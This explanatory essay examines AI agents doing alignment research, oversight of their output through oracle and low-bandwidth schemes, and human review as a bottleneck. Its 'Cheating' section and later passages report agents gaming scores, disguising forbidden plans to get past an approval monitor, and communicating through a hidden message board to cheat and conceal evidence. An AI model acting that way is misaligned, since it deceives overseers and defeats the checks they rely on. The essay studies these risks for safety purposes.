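The agents needed a variety of benchmarks to find methods that generalised. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the agents had not seen, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 per cent on the other. Three further teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and on average their winning methods made almost no difference to results on the other benchmarks.

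Every method also had to pass a check for damage to the model's general abilities, which tested general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. The check rejected a method only if the drop was clearly larger than measurement error, which in practice meant more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, although instruction-following got worse under every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is unlikely that all ten are. The first version of the study described the methods as "preserving" general ability, and the later one says "largely preserving".

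### Papers written before the results

The agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues designed the system to leave a readable record. Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the five research agents then repeatedly read the survey and earlier results, chose an idea, wrote a paper about it, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and submitted the model for scoring.

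The paper describes the method, the reasons for trying it, the training data and the settings, and it cites at least five earlier works. One example, for sycophancy, is based on the observation that models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The agent proposed asking the model a question, challenging its answer with a line such as "Are you sure?", and generating two replies, one that keeps the answer and one that gives in. Training would then make the first kind more likely and the second less likely.

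The paper contains no results, because the agent writes it before training begins. The system freezes the text under a permanent identifier and later publishes it unchanged beside the score, so the agent can't invent a new explanation to suit the outcome. However, the paper explains only why the method should work, so a reader who wants to know why it did work has to investigate further.

AI monitors check each method before training. One reads the code and rejects the method if it uses benchmark data or learns from the output of a larger model. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if the two differ in any important way, or if the paper leaves out something a reader would need to repeat the experiment. Approval covers only the exact code that was checked, and the scoring system does not accept unapproved code.

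Each result then goes to a shared forum with a copy of the code, and a leaderboard ranks all the methods. The agents use both to build on one another's work. When the researchers removed the forum and leaderboard from a sycophancy run, the best score fell from 23 to 17 per cent, although repeated runs varied by more than that. The leaderboard also helps people choose what to read. Reading all 1,601 papers at ten minutes each would take nearly seven working weeks, but someone could read the top three for each failure in a day.

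Reading only the top entries makes sense if the ranking is reliable, but the audits suggest it is only roughly reliable. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 in the Petri audit, slightly better than the winner's 5.7. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method achieved most of the winner's improvement. The lowest-ranked methods did worse, and one from the bottom of the deception leaderboard left the model more deceptive than before.

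The agents produced many methods, but most were similar. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer one reply over another. The agents mostly followed the dominant approach in the published literature. When the researchers accepted only ideas that an AI judge found surprising, the new methods matched or beat the old ones on the benchmarks. In the audits, the new methods did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

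### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. Each person had published a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method under the same rules as the agents. They could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then built each method and trained a model with it three times.

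The human ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human one on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents' best method closed 67 per cent of the gap, compared with 10 per cent for the best human idea.

The agents had a large advantage because they could see a result and try again, while the people submitted an idea without learning how it did. The scoring increased this advantage, because an idea that helps on two benchmarks and slightly hurts on a third scores zero, and someone who sees that can often fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better, with more time and resources.

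The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a random error of three points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. That could not explain the gap on jailbreaks, but it could account for much of the 14-point lead on sycophancy, where the best human idea closed 12 per cent.

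On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The agent also added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, meant to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything a user says.

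An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. The $4 excludes GPUs, whereas the $22 in the April experiment included computing. At these rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960 before computing, and a person spending the full eight hours on one idea would cost $1,200. The agents' price advantage is therefore mostly that they can test more ideas for the same money.

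Human ideas did not help the agents either. The 30 runs in which the team started from a researcher's proposal went about as well as the 30 in which it chose its own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but that variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In April, by contrast, separate starting points helped a great deal. One possible reason for the difference is that the August problems already had well-known solutions in the literature, which both groups of agents had read. For the same reason, the test is weak evidence about the value of human ideas in general.

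### Training a more capable model

In most of the August work, a strong agent improved much weaker models. The plan for automated alignment needs weaker agents to improve stronger models. Chen and colleagues ran a small test of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a copy saved partway through training). The checkpoint had received some training on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. It was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability.

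Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It had to reduce all ten failures at once, without making the model refuse harmless requests more often or become better at recognising tests. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples, whereas published training recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands or more. That solution closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

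The comparison somewhat favors Sonnet 5, which was optimizing for the same kind of Petri audit used for the final score, whereas Anthropic's full training has to deal with many more problems than these ten. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding does not directly apply to alignment overall. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

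In two longer runs, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model against ten kinds of harm, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model scored 48 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 22. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 refused too much. Without the restriction on refusals, the agents' apparent progress would have come largely from making the model less useful.

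### Cheating

The August design prevented some of the tricks from April. The agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. The data for the final benchmark was stored under a separate user account that they could not read. After each run, a monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious.

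This process identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to resemble a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approves methods. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The study reported none of the 39 as a method.

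The true rate may be higher than 2.4 per cent, which includes only what the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder to raise its score could tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs in ways that are harder to see.

### Problems without a score

Both experiments used problems that people already knew how to measure. Anthropic chose the April task because it was unusually well suited to automation, and warns in its summary that the result does not make current models general-purpose alignment scientists. The second version of the August study changed "alignment failures" in the title to "well-characterized alignment failures" and dropped the word "reliably".

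A new or rare failure has no benchmark, so agents of this kind would have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training that let these agents try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could fall behind other AI research for this reason.

Choosing which problems to work on is also hard to score. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) uses pairs of research proposals as a test. People reached 77 per cent agreement on it and Claude Fable 5 reached 60 per cent, while guessing would give 50.

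## Do the arguments for short answers apply to large volumes of research?

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the low-bandwidth oracle to answer one short question at a time. Its safety depends on four premises: people inspect every allowed answer in advance, separate answers do not combine into something dangerous, the reward ends with the episode, and people verify each part of a long answer before asking for the next. The agents in Anthropic's August experiment wrote 1,601 programs in total. At that volume, some of these premises no longer hold, and others hold only in a weaker form.

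### Inspecting every answer in advance

A five-bit answer is one of 32 possible answers, and people can read all 32 before the oracle chooses. Nobody can read every possible research paper in advance, and the number of possible papers depends on how much information English carries.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated this by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. A letter that readers can easily guess gives them little information. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) puts his result at about one bit per character. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry 4.8 bits. Language models, which also predict what comes next, give similar figures. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) reports Shannon's bounds as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter and cites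 later estimates as high as 1.77.

A 10,000-word paper has about 60,000 characters including spaces, so at one bit per character it carries about 60,000 bits. Shannon's bounds would give 36,000 to 78,000. The true figure may be lower, because *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that text keeps getting easier to predict as a model sees more of it, up to at least 10,000 characters. If one explanation for this is right, a character late in a long text carries less than half a bit. AI text seems to carry about as much information per character as human text. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates 0.74 bits per character for long prose by GPT-5 and 0.77 for human prose.

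The choice of estimate makes no practical difference. At half a bit per character, the number of possible 10,000-word papers has about 9,000 digits.

Research agents can also write far more than one paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) gives token counts for two mathematical results. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of a word. An Anthropic model wrote about 31 million tokens while proving a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. About ten thousand OpenAI agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours while proving a result about the equations of fluid flow. The table converts these counts to bits at one bit per character, which is only a rough estimate for mathematical text.

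| Output | Approximate bits | Equivalent in five-bit answers |
|---|---|---|
| One choice from 32 answers | 5 | 1 |
| A 10,000-word paper | 60,000 | 12,000 |
| 31 million tokens | 140 million | 28 million |
| 130 billion tokens | 600 billion | 120 billion |

Most of this text was working material. Mathematicians received the fluid-flow result as a 166-page report. Reading all 130 billion tokens at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 3,000 working years.

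People can read a paper after an agent has written it, but this is a weaker safeguard than inspecting a list of possible answers before an AI chooses one. At that point, the AI has had no chance to tailor its answer to the people inspecting the list. An agent can tailor a paper to its readers, and if the paper contains a misleading argument, the first reader is exposed to it while still judging whether it is misleading.

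Anthropic's August system replaced the list with rules that an AI monitor enforced. Rules like these exclude known kinds of bad answer, while a list excludes everything people have not approved, including dangers nobody has thought of.

### Combining separate answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose finalizing one oracle's answer and reward before running the next, to keep the two from splitting a dangerous message between them.

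By design, the August experiment did the opposite, with five agents extending one another's programs as they worked. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of methods. For 160 methods, about the average per failure in the experiment, there are 12,720 pairs and almost 670,000 groups of three.

The danger is smaller for programs than these numbers suggest. Each method had to be self-contained, so an agent that combined two earlier methods had to put both into one program, and the monitor read that program before it ran. The monitor would therefore have checked the pieces together, even if each was harmless alone.

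Agents can also influence each other without sharing a program. An agent that reads a colleague's explanation may adopt its assumptions, and the forum was meant to spread ideas this way. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano warned of two ways a group could misbehave even if every member is cooperative. First, a group copies some patterns of behaviour and drops others, and this selection could favour patterns that pursue aims of their own. Second, a series of innocent steps could lead to a bad result. If one member works out what the user wants and another works out which action best achieves it, the group ends up optimizing a description of the user's wishes that may be wrong.

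Keeping agents apart would reduce these risks but might harm the research, as the August run without a forum weakly suggested. Separation can also fail. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

### Ending the reward with the episode

An episodic reward stops an oracle from spreading a message across its answers only if the oracle is a reward maximizer and the episode has a clear end.

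Neither condition clearly holds for the August agents. Claude Opus 4.8 had finished its training before the experiment began, so a place on the leaderboard gave the agent information about its performance but was not a reward in Armstrong and O'Rourke's sense. The agent's response to that information depended on the habits it had learned in training. Each new attempt started in a fresh session, much like a new episode, but the agent kept a file of what it had tried and how it had scored, so it could plan across sessions.

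Some of the cheating works only over several attempts. For example, resubmitting an unchanged method can raise its score because the leaderboard counts the best result, so an unlucky repeat wastes time but doesn't lower the score.

Agents also don't always act as if only their own run mattered. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes the same investigation as METR's report, describes some agents that deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn from what happened. A system that cared only about its reward for the current episode would have had no reason to do this unless it expected to lose anyway.

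Developers could try to restore the premise by training research agents on strictly episodic rewards. The August task would suit this, because each attempt was short and a computer scored it. But an agent rewarded only for its next score would usually do best by resubmitting the top method on the leaderboard, since most new ideas do worse. Rewarding only improvements would remove that incentive, but a failed experiment that the next agent could learn from would still earn no reward.

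Short episodes pose a further problem for alignment research. People may most want to know whether a method still works after months of use or in a more capable model. A reward given at the end of the episode has to rely on some quicker measure, which gives the agent a reason to satisfy that measure.

### Verifying each part before the next

The remaining premise can still hold at high volume, because it doesn't require the parts to be short. A team could let an agent write a 500-line program, then test it thoroughly before letting any agent build on it. The team would then be limiting how much unverified work may accumulate instead of how much the AI may write.

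Human verification slows the research. Suppose a person needs an hour to verify a method and works eight hours a day. Five agents that produce 160 methods in 48 hours would keep that person busy for 20 working days. If nobody may build on a method until the person has approved it, the agents would spend most of that time waiting.

Anthropic's system did settle each agent's attempt before that agent began the next, and it avoided the delay by having machines do the checks. The value of the premise then depends on how much those checks establish.

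Tests of research rarely accept only one answer. A program or formal proof can vary in many places and still pass, for example in the order of two steps or the wording of a training example.

The important quantity is therefore the number of choices the check leaves open, which is hard to measure. Unlike the possible answers on a list, the ways a program could vary and still pass are not easy for a reviewer to count.

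### Code that runs before anyone reads it

The discussion so far treats an AI's output as something people read, as the oracle papers did. Even if an oracle's answer were a harmful program, a person would still have to decide to run it.

Research agents run their own code, which can delete files, use a network connection or alter training data whether or not anyone has read it. Shortening the report that people receive doesn't prevent this. The system could run hundreds of programs and then send its supervisors a single line of well under 100 bits, naming the winning method.

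In 2019 a blogger called Steve, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, proposed a rule that would have kept oracles clearly distinct from agents: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can match people across most kinds of thinking.) He was answering the objection that agents would always outcompete oracles because they can do more and work faster. Steve thought that some limit would eventually be necessary, and that outside auditors had a better chance of enforcing a simple rule than of judging whether an agent's actions were cautious enough.

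One commenter replied that keeping people in the loop may make little difference if they approve whatever appears on the screen. The commenter also said that leaving people out can be an advantage, as in high-speed trading, so competitors would keep pushing towards it. Steve has since added a note that the post contains errors and does not reflect his current thinking.

An agent that trains models breaks the rule within minutes of starting. The remaining protections, such as a separate computer account for the hidden test data, limit what its code can reach. These protections can be strong, but software barriers may have flaws that a capable agent can find, whereas a short list of answers is safe even if the oracle understands exactly how the system works.

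The final product of each method in the August work was a trained model, which people also cannot read. Even the smallest model had about 2 billion parameters, or 32 billion bits at 16 bits each. People can read the program that adjusted the parameters and test how the model behaves, but they cannot inspect the parameters one by one as they would a list of answers.

### Choosing one method out of 160

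A leaderboard can make research look like a low-bandwidth channel. Suppose agents submit 160 methods for reducing deception, a computer ranks them, and the developers adopt the winner. The choice carries at most

log₂(160) ≈ 7.3 bits

which is a little more than a choice among 128 answers. Ten such choices, one for each failure in the August experiment, would carry at most 73 bits, less than a short sentence.

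The developers, however, adopt the whole winning program. If it has 12,000 characters, and code is about as predictable as English, it contains about 12,000 bits, more than 1,600 times the 7.3 bits needed to identify the winning entry. The agents had already supplied the rest of the information when they wrote the entries.

This differs from a list of 160 companies, because people know what is on such a list before they ask the question. Choosing from it conveys only 7.3 bits. The leaderboard would have the same property only if people inspected all 160 programs before seeing the scores and removed any they did not trust. At an hour each, this would take four weeks for one failure. The leaderboard is more like John Wentworth's short password that unlocks a long message, because the program is already on the server and a few bits are enough to put it into use.

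The ranking gives some protection that an oracle's choice would not. A computer picks the winner from test results, so an agent can't get a program adopted just by naming it and has to write one that scores well.

But the search also favours any program that scores well for a bad reason. Christiano's post measures how hard an unusual question is to find by the number of random samples someone would have to draw before it turned up, and the same reasoning applies to methods. Suppose one method in every 160 exploits an unnoticed flaw in the benchmarks. The chance that a run of 160 contains at least one is

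1 − (159/160)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

and the leaderboard would tend to place it near the top. No agent needs to intend this. It follows from trying many methods and keeping the one with the highest score, which is why Chen and colleagues tested their winners on benchmarks and audits that the agents had not seen.

### Is bandwidth the right thing to limit?

The leaderboard suggests an objection to the whole approach, that the number of bits in an answer has little to do with how much harm it can do. A one-bit answer about whether a new AI system is safe to deploy could cause a disaster if it is wrong. A table of the first 10,000 primes is much longer, but its author can't use it to mislead anyone who can check the arithmetic.

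Armstrong and O'Rourke's own work supports the objection. Their counterfactual oracle has no limit on output. People can put any number of questions to it in one episode, and it earns

R = I_E (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m))

which adds up its scores for *m* forecasts if an erasure occurs and is zero otherwise. That design relies on the incentive alone, which works the same way however long the answers are.

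Research graded by outcome has some of the same advantage. In the August experiment, a computer scored each trained model, so an agent could not raise its score by writing a more convincing paper for human readers. Agents still had a reason to mislead the monitor, which each method had to get past, and in eight attempts an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan. But the monitor is a program, so researchers can test it against known tricks before they rely on it.

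The best reply in defense of low bandwidth is that it limits how much people have to inspect. If an AI can send only 32 different messages, people know exactly what they have to consider, and a more capable AI cannot add to the list. At ten minutes per message, they could examine all of them in a little over five hours. The total grows quickly with message length, and examining every 20-bit message would take one person about 87 working years, but the total is still known. There is no comparable figure for a research program, where a reviewer can spend a month and still not know how much remains to find.

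This reply does not work for the one-bit verdict on deployment, because the danger is that the verdict is wrong, and people cannot detect that by inspecting the word "safe" or "unsafe". Limiting how much people must inspect helps against messages that do harm by being read, such as manipulative arguments. When advice does harm by being followed, people need evidence that it is correct, and a short answer contains none.

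### Limiting what the overseer reads

A bandwidth limit can apply to the reader instead of the AI. Christiano developed this idea as part of iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme in which a human overseer answers a hard question by dividing it among several AI assistants. Developers train a new model to imitate the overseer and assistants working together, then use copies of that model as the assistants in the next round.

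*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to work on a task and may read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, but it can pass other material to copies of itself without reading it.

The purpose is to protect the overseer from an "attack", an input that would turn a cooperative person against the task, such as a clever but misleading philosophical argument or blackmail. Adding more people does not help, because an argument that persuades one copy of an overseer will persuade ten, and a corrupted copy could pass the argument on to the others.

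Christiano's hope is that some questions are too simple to contain an attack, and that people can break every complicated question down until only those remain. He defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability of getting Q from a particular way of generating questions at random. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits.

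Breaking a question down helps only if the parts are simpler by this measure. "When did it happen?" is a useful part of many questions about causes and consequences, so seeing it reveals little about the original question. Christiano shows that if every question has 16 parts, each part must discard about five bits of information about the original, which means that someone who sees one part should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the whole question.

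Christiano felt fairly safe relying on a set of 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) to contain no attack and unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and he did not know where between them attacks would begin. His confidence in the smaller set came from a rough calculation of how well people could test it. One person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people about 2 million. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people sampling at random, so a year's work by ten people would be about as good as testing 100 million random questions. This is closer to a method than anything Armstrong and O'Rourke offered for estimating the smallest dangerous message, though it rests on Christiano's intuition about how much better a deliberate search would be.

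The limits are very tight. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* equates the range with 10 to 38 words of typical English, but this assumes less than half a bit per character. At one bit per character, the range is about 4 to 17 words. A 60,000-bit paper would reach its overseers in more than 2,000 pieces of 27 bits, and no overseer would see the whole argument.

Much would be lost if each overseer saw only a fragment of the work. A good translator relies on the whole sentence, often without being able to explain how, and Christiano accepts that translation would get worse under this restriction. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only looking up the words in a dictionary. Research depends on similar skills. An experienced reviewer may sense that a result is too clean for the experiment that produced it, but could not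 tell this from a few words of the methods section.

The set of inputs is finite, so in principle someone could record the overseer's response to each and replace the person with a lookup table. Anyone who believes the scheme can supervise research must therefore believe that enough copies of the table could too. Christiano treats this as an open question.

Christiano gives one encouraging example, in which two debaters argue before a judge about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, and has to defend that with simpler claims about the edges of the ears, until the debaters disagree about a single pixel. The judge looks only at that pixel. Christiano played three rounds and thought that the honest side could win quite easily. A reviewer could settle a dispute over a long paper in the same way, by reading one line of its data, if the argument could be reduced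 to a disagreement about that line. It is much less clear what a reviewer could check to settle whether an experiment on a weak model applies to a stronger one.

Low-bandwidth oversight is attractive for research agents because it does not limit how much the AI can write. It protects the reader, but it does not protect against code that runs without being read. It also does not ensure that overseers who are each safe are safe as a group, which Christiano listed as a separate unsolved problem.

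### Hostile AIs and honest mistakes

Both the short list and the low-bandwidth overseer guard against output that would turn people against their own interests. Much of the current concern about the volume of AI research is not about such output. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave ordinary coding agents a field of study and access to the literature, and told them to make correct and useful progress. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers estimated that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked and did not suspect the agents of working against them, but they could not say how much of the rest was right.

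An agent that breaks rules to get a good score falls between a hostile agent and one that makes honest mistakes. Greenblatt reports that the agents on the message board cooperated at length to cheat on an evaluation and tried to hide the evidence, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Such an agent is dangerous even without a plan to escape, and an oracle's list of answers was not designed with it in mind.

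The difference affects what kind of checking is enough. Suppose 80 of the 1,601 August methods, or 5 per cent, contained an honest mistake that a careful reader would notice. A random sample of 100 methods would include about five of them, with a less than 1 per cent chance of including none. Reviewers could learn roughly how reliable the whole collection was by checking a sixteenth of it.

Suppose that a hostile agent had hidden one harmful program among the 1,601. The same sample would include it only 6 per cent of the time, and the reviewers would still have to recognise a fault that the agent had tried to conceal. Against such an agent, people have to check everything they intend to use or prevent the harmful program from having any effect.

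A short answer reduces what a hostile AI can hide, but it offers little protection from honest mistakes. If an oracle is wrong about which training method works best, shortening its answer from 60,000 bits to five doesn't correct the error.

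## Has human review become the limit on AI-run research?

A binding constraint is the resource that limits a whole process. It is the only resource that raises output when more of it is added. Suppose a team's agents can finish 40 experiments a day, but its staff can review only eight. If the team uses only reviewed results, it gets eight a day, however many computers it buys.

Whether people can keep up depends on three numbers:

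share reviewed = H / (N × h), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

The agents in Anthropic's August experiment wrote 1,601 papers. If each review took two hours, reviewing them all would take 3,202 hours, or 80 working weeks for one person. Ten people who each spent one day a week reviewing for a month would have 320 hours, enough for a tenth of the papers.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses the same ratio to show why hiring reviewers may bring only temporary relief. Naito assumes that the work to review grows by a fixed annual percentage, while hiring adds roughly the same number of reviewers each year. The work then eventually overtakes the reviewers, however many there are at the start. A one-off doubling of the staff postpones that moment by 2.6 years if the work grows by 30 per cent a year, and by one year if it doubles every year. Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and journals,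 which can't control how much people send them. An AI company decides how many agents to run, so it can partly control its backlog.

The second calculation concerns speed. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose that review takes a fifth of the time on a research project and stays as slow as before, so that p is 0.8.

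| Speed-up of everything except review | Speed-up of the whole project | Review's share of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 20% |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 33% |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 96% |

Even if agents did everything except human review instantly, the project would go only five times faster. Doubling the speed of review would raise that limit to ten times.

When a project waits for its reviewers, a shortage of them creates a queue and slows the work, as Amdahl's law describes. A team can also go ahead without review. The shortage then no longer slows the team, but unread work piles up and people can vouch for less of what the team produces.

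### What AI companies report

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that "human code review has become a new bottleneck" at the company. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

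Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. They also cite a March poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the Claude Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Managers put a much lower value on AI tools a few months earlier. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic's alignment managers said in an informal poll around November 2025 that they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep AI assistants and coding tools. If a team with AI can do the same work with 25 per cent fewer people, each person's output has risen by a third.

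Taking the eightfold and fourfold figures at face value, Amdahl's law gives

1 / ((1 − p) + p/8) = 4, so p = 6/7

which would mean that a seventh of the work had not sped up at all. That seventh could be review, but it could also be meetings, deciding what to build, or waiting for a model to train. Favaro and Clark don't say how long new code waits for a reviewer or how many hours reviewing takes, so outsiders can't tell how tight the bottleneck is. They also report a different shortage, with employees coming up with far more ideas and projects than Anthropic can pursue.

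One of their examples shows that a large amount of code does not always need a matching amount of reading. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the work. Reading the fixes at an hour each would have taken 20 working weeks, but the engineer could see from the error rate that they worked, though it would not show whether a fix had caused some other problem.

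*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) compares the time OpenAI's agents spend working with the time its staff do. Until June, the agents worked fewer hours in total than the staff. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. If a researcher needed an hour to check three hours of an agent's work, checking it all would take the entire day.

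Researchers steered the agents as well as checking their finished work. In over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone stepped in at least once to redirect the agent. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes, so its success rates leave out the results that are hardest to review.

OpenAI's November figures, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), are for agents working without help. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate was 46 per cent in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. *AI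 agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

At a success rate of 46 per cent, about 54 of every 100 tasks fail or need help, and someone has to find out which ones. Crashes are easy to spot, but an agent can also return a plausible analysis that is wrong, so the researcher has to check the apparent successes too. At 25 per cent, it may be quicker for the researcher to write the code than to sort the good attempts from the bad.

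In its September report, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. It also names computing power as a limit, but does not single out human review.

### Reading less of the code

Some researchers have responded to the volume by reading less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that there was no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had written, and that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, placed the company at a stage of AI adoption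 in which development is automatic and people step in only for exceptions.

These are remarks by individuals, and nobody has measured how common it is for researchers to stop reading code. They do suggest that research does not always wait for human review.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same change in public data from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Contributors submit code changes as "pull requests", which others can review and comment on before someone accepts them. The study covers 2,135 projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compares the first three months of 2024, before AI coding agents were in wide use, with the nine months to June 2026.

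Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose 183 per cent, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. Over the same period, human reviewers left fewer comments per line. The rate was about four comments per thousand lines in early 2024, and by June 2026 it had fallen to 46 per cent of that level for changes with no sign of AI use and to 36 per cent for changes with signs of it. About 80 per cent of the changes without detectable AI use still received at least one human review, the same share as in 2024.

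Multiplying the two trends gives a rough idea of how much reviewing each contributor's work received. Code per contributor grew 2.83 times, and comments per line fell to between 0.36 and 0.46 of their earlier rate, so the number of comments changed by a factor of between

2.83 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 and 2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

The amount of commenting therefore stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the amount of code nearly tripled. This pattern would occur if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give. The estimate is rough because the two trends come from different sets of pull requests.

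The study also found 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which people usually manage only with automated tools. The share of these accounts' changes that received a human review fell from about half to below 30 per cent. The share fell less, to about 40 per cent, in projects that were active throughout the study. Only 3 to 7 per cent of changes received a comment on a particular line of code. These accounts produced 15 per cent of all merged changes by the spring of 2026, up from 5 per cent two years earlier.

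Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say. Comments per line could also fall because the code has improved, AI reviewers now catch the small faults, or colleagues discuss changes elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues counted automatically generated files as code, so a change could look neglected because it contained thousands of lines that nobody needed to read.

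Their method for detecting AI is also limited because it relies on labels that only some coding tools leave behind. It found these labels in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period. The true share must be higher, so many of the "non-AI" changes probably contain AI code. This could explain why comments fell almost as much on those changes, but people may also have started reviewing differently for another reason. Open-source projects may not resemble the private code of a company like OpenAI. Bodkin and colleagues see falling comment rates as a reason to investigate further, and propose that independent auditors question researchers about their own work.

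The blog post *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who estimated that using AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. Amdahl's law predicts this when some later step stays slow. Review is one such step, along with testing, fixing and deciding whether a new version is worth releasing.

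### Backlogs in science

Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Checking uses up a large share of the time saved, but not all of it. The survey figures are scientists' own estimates, and two of the three organisations behind the survey sell or develop AI.

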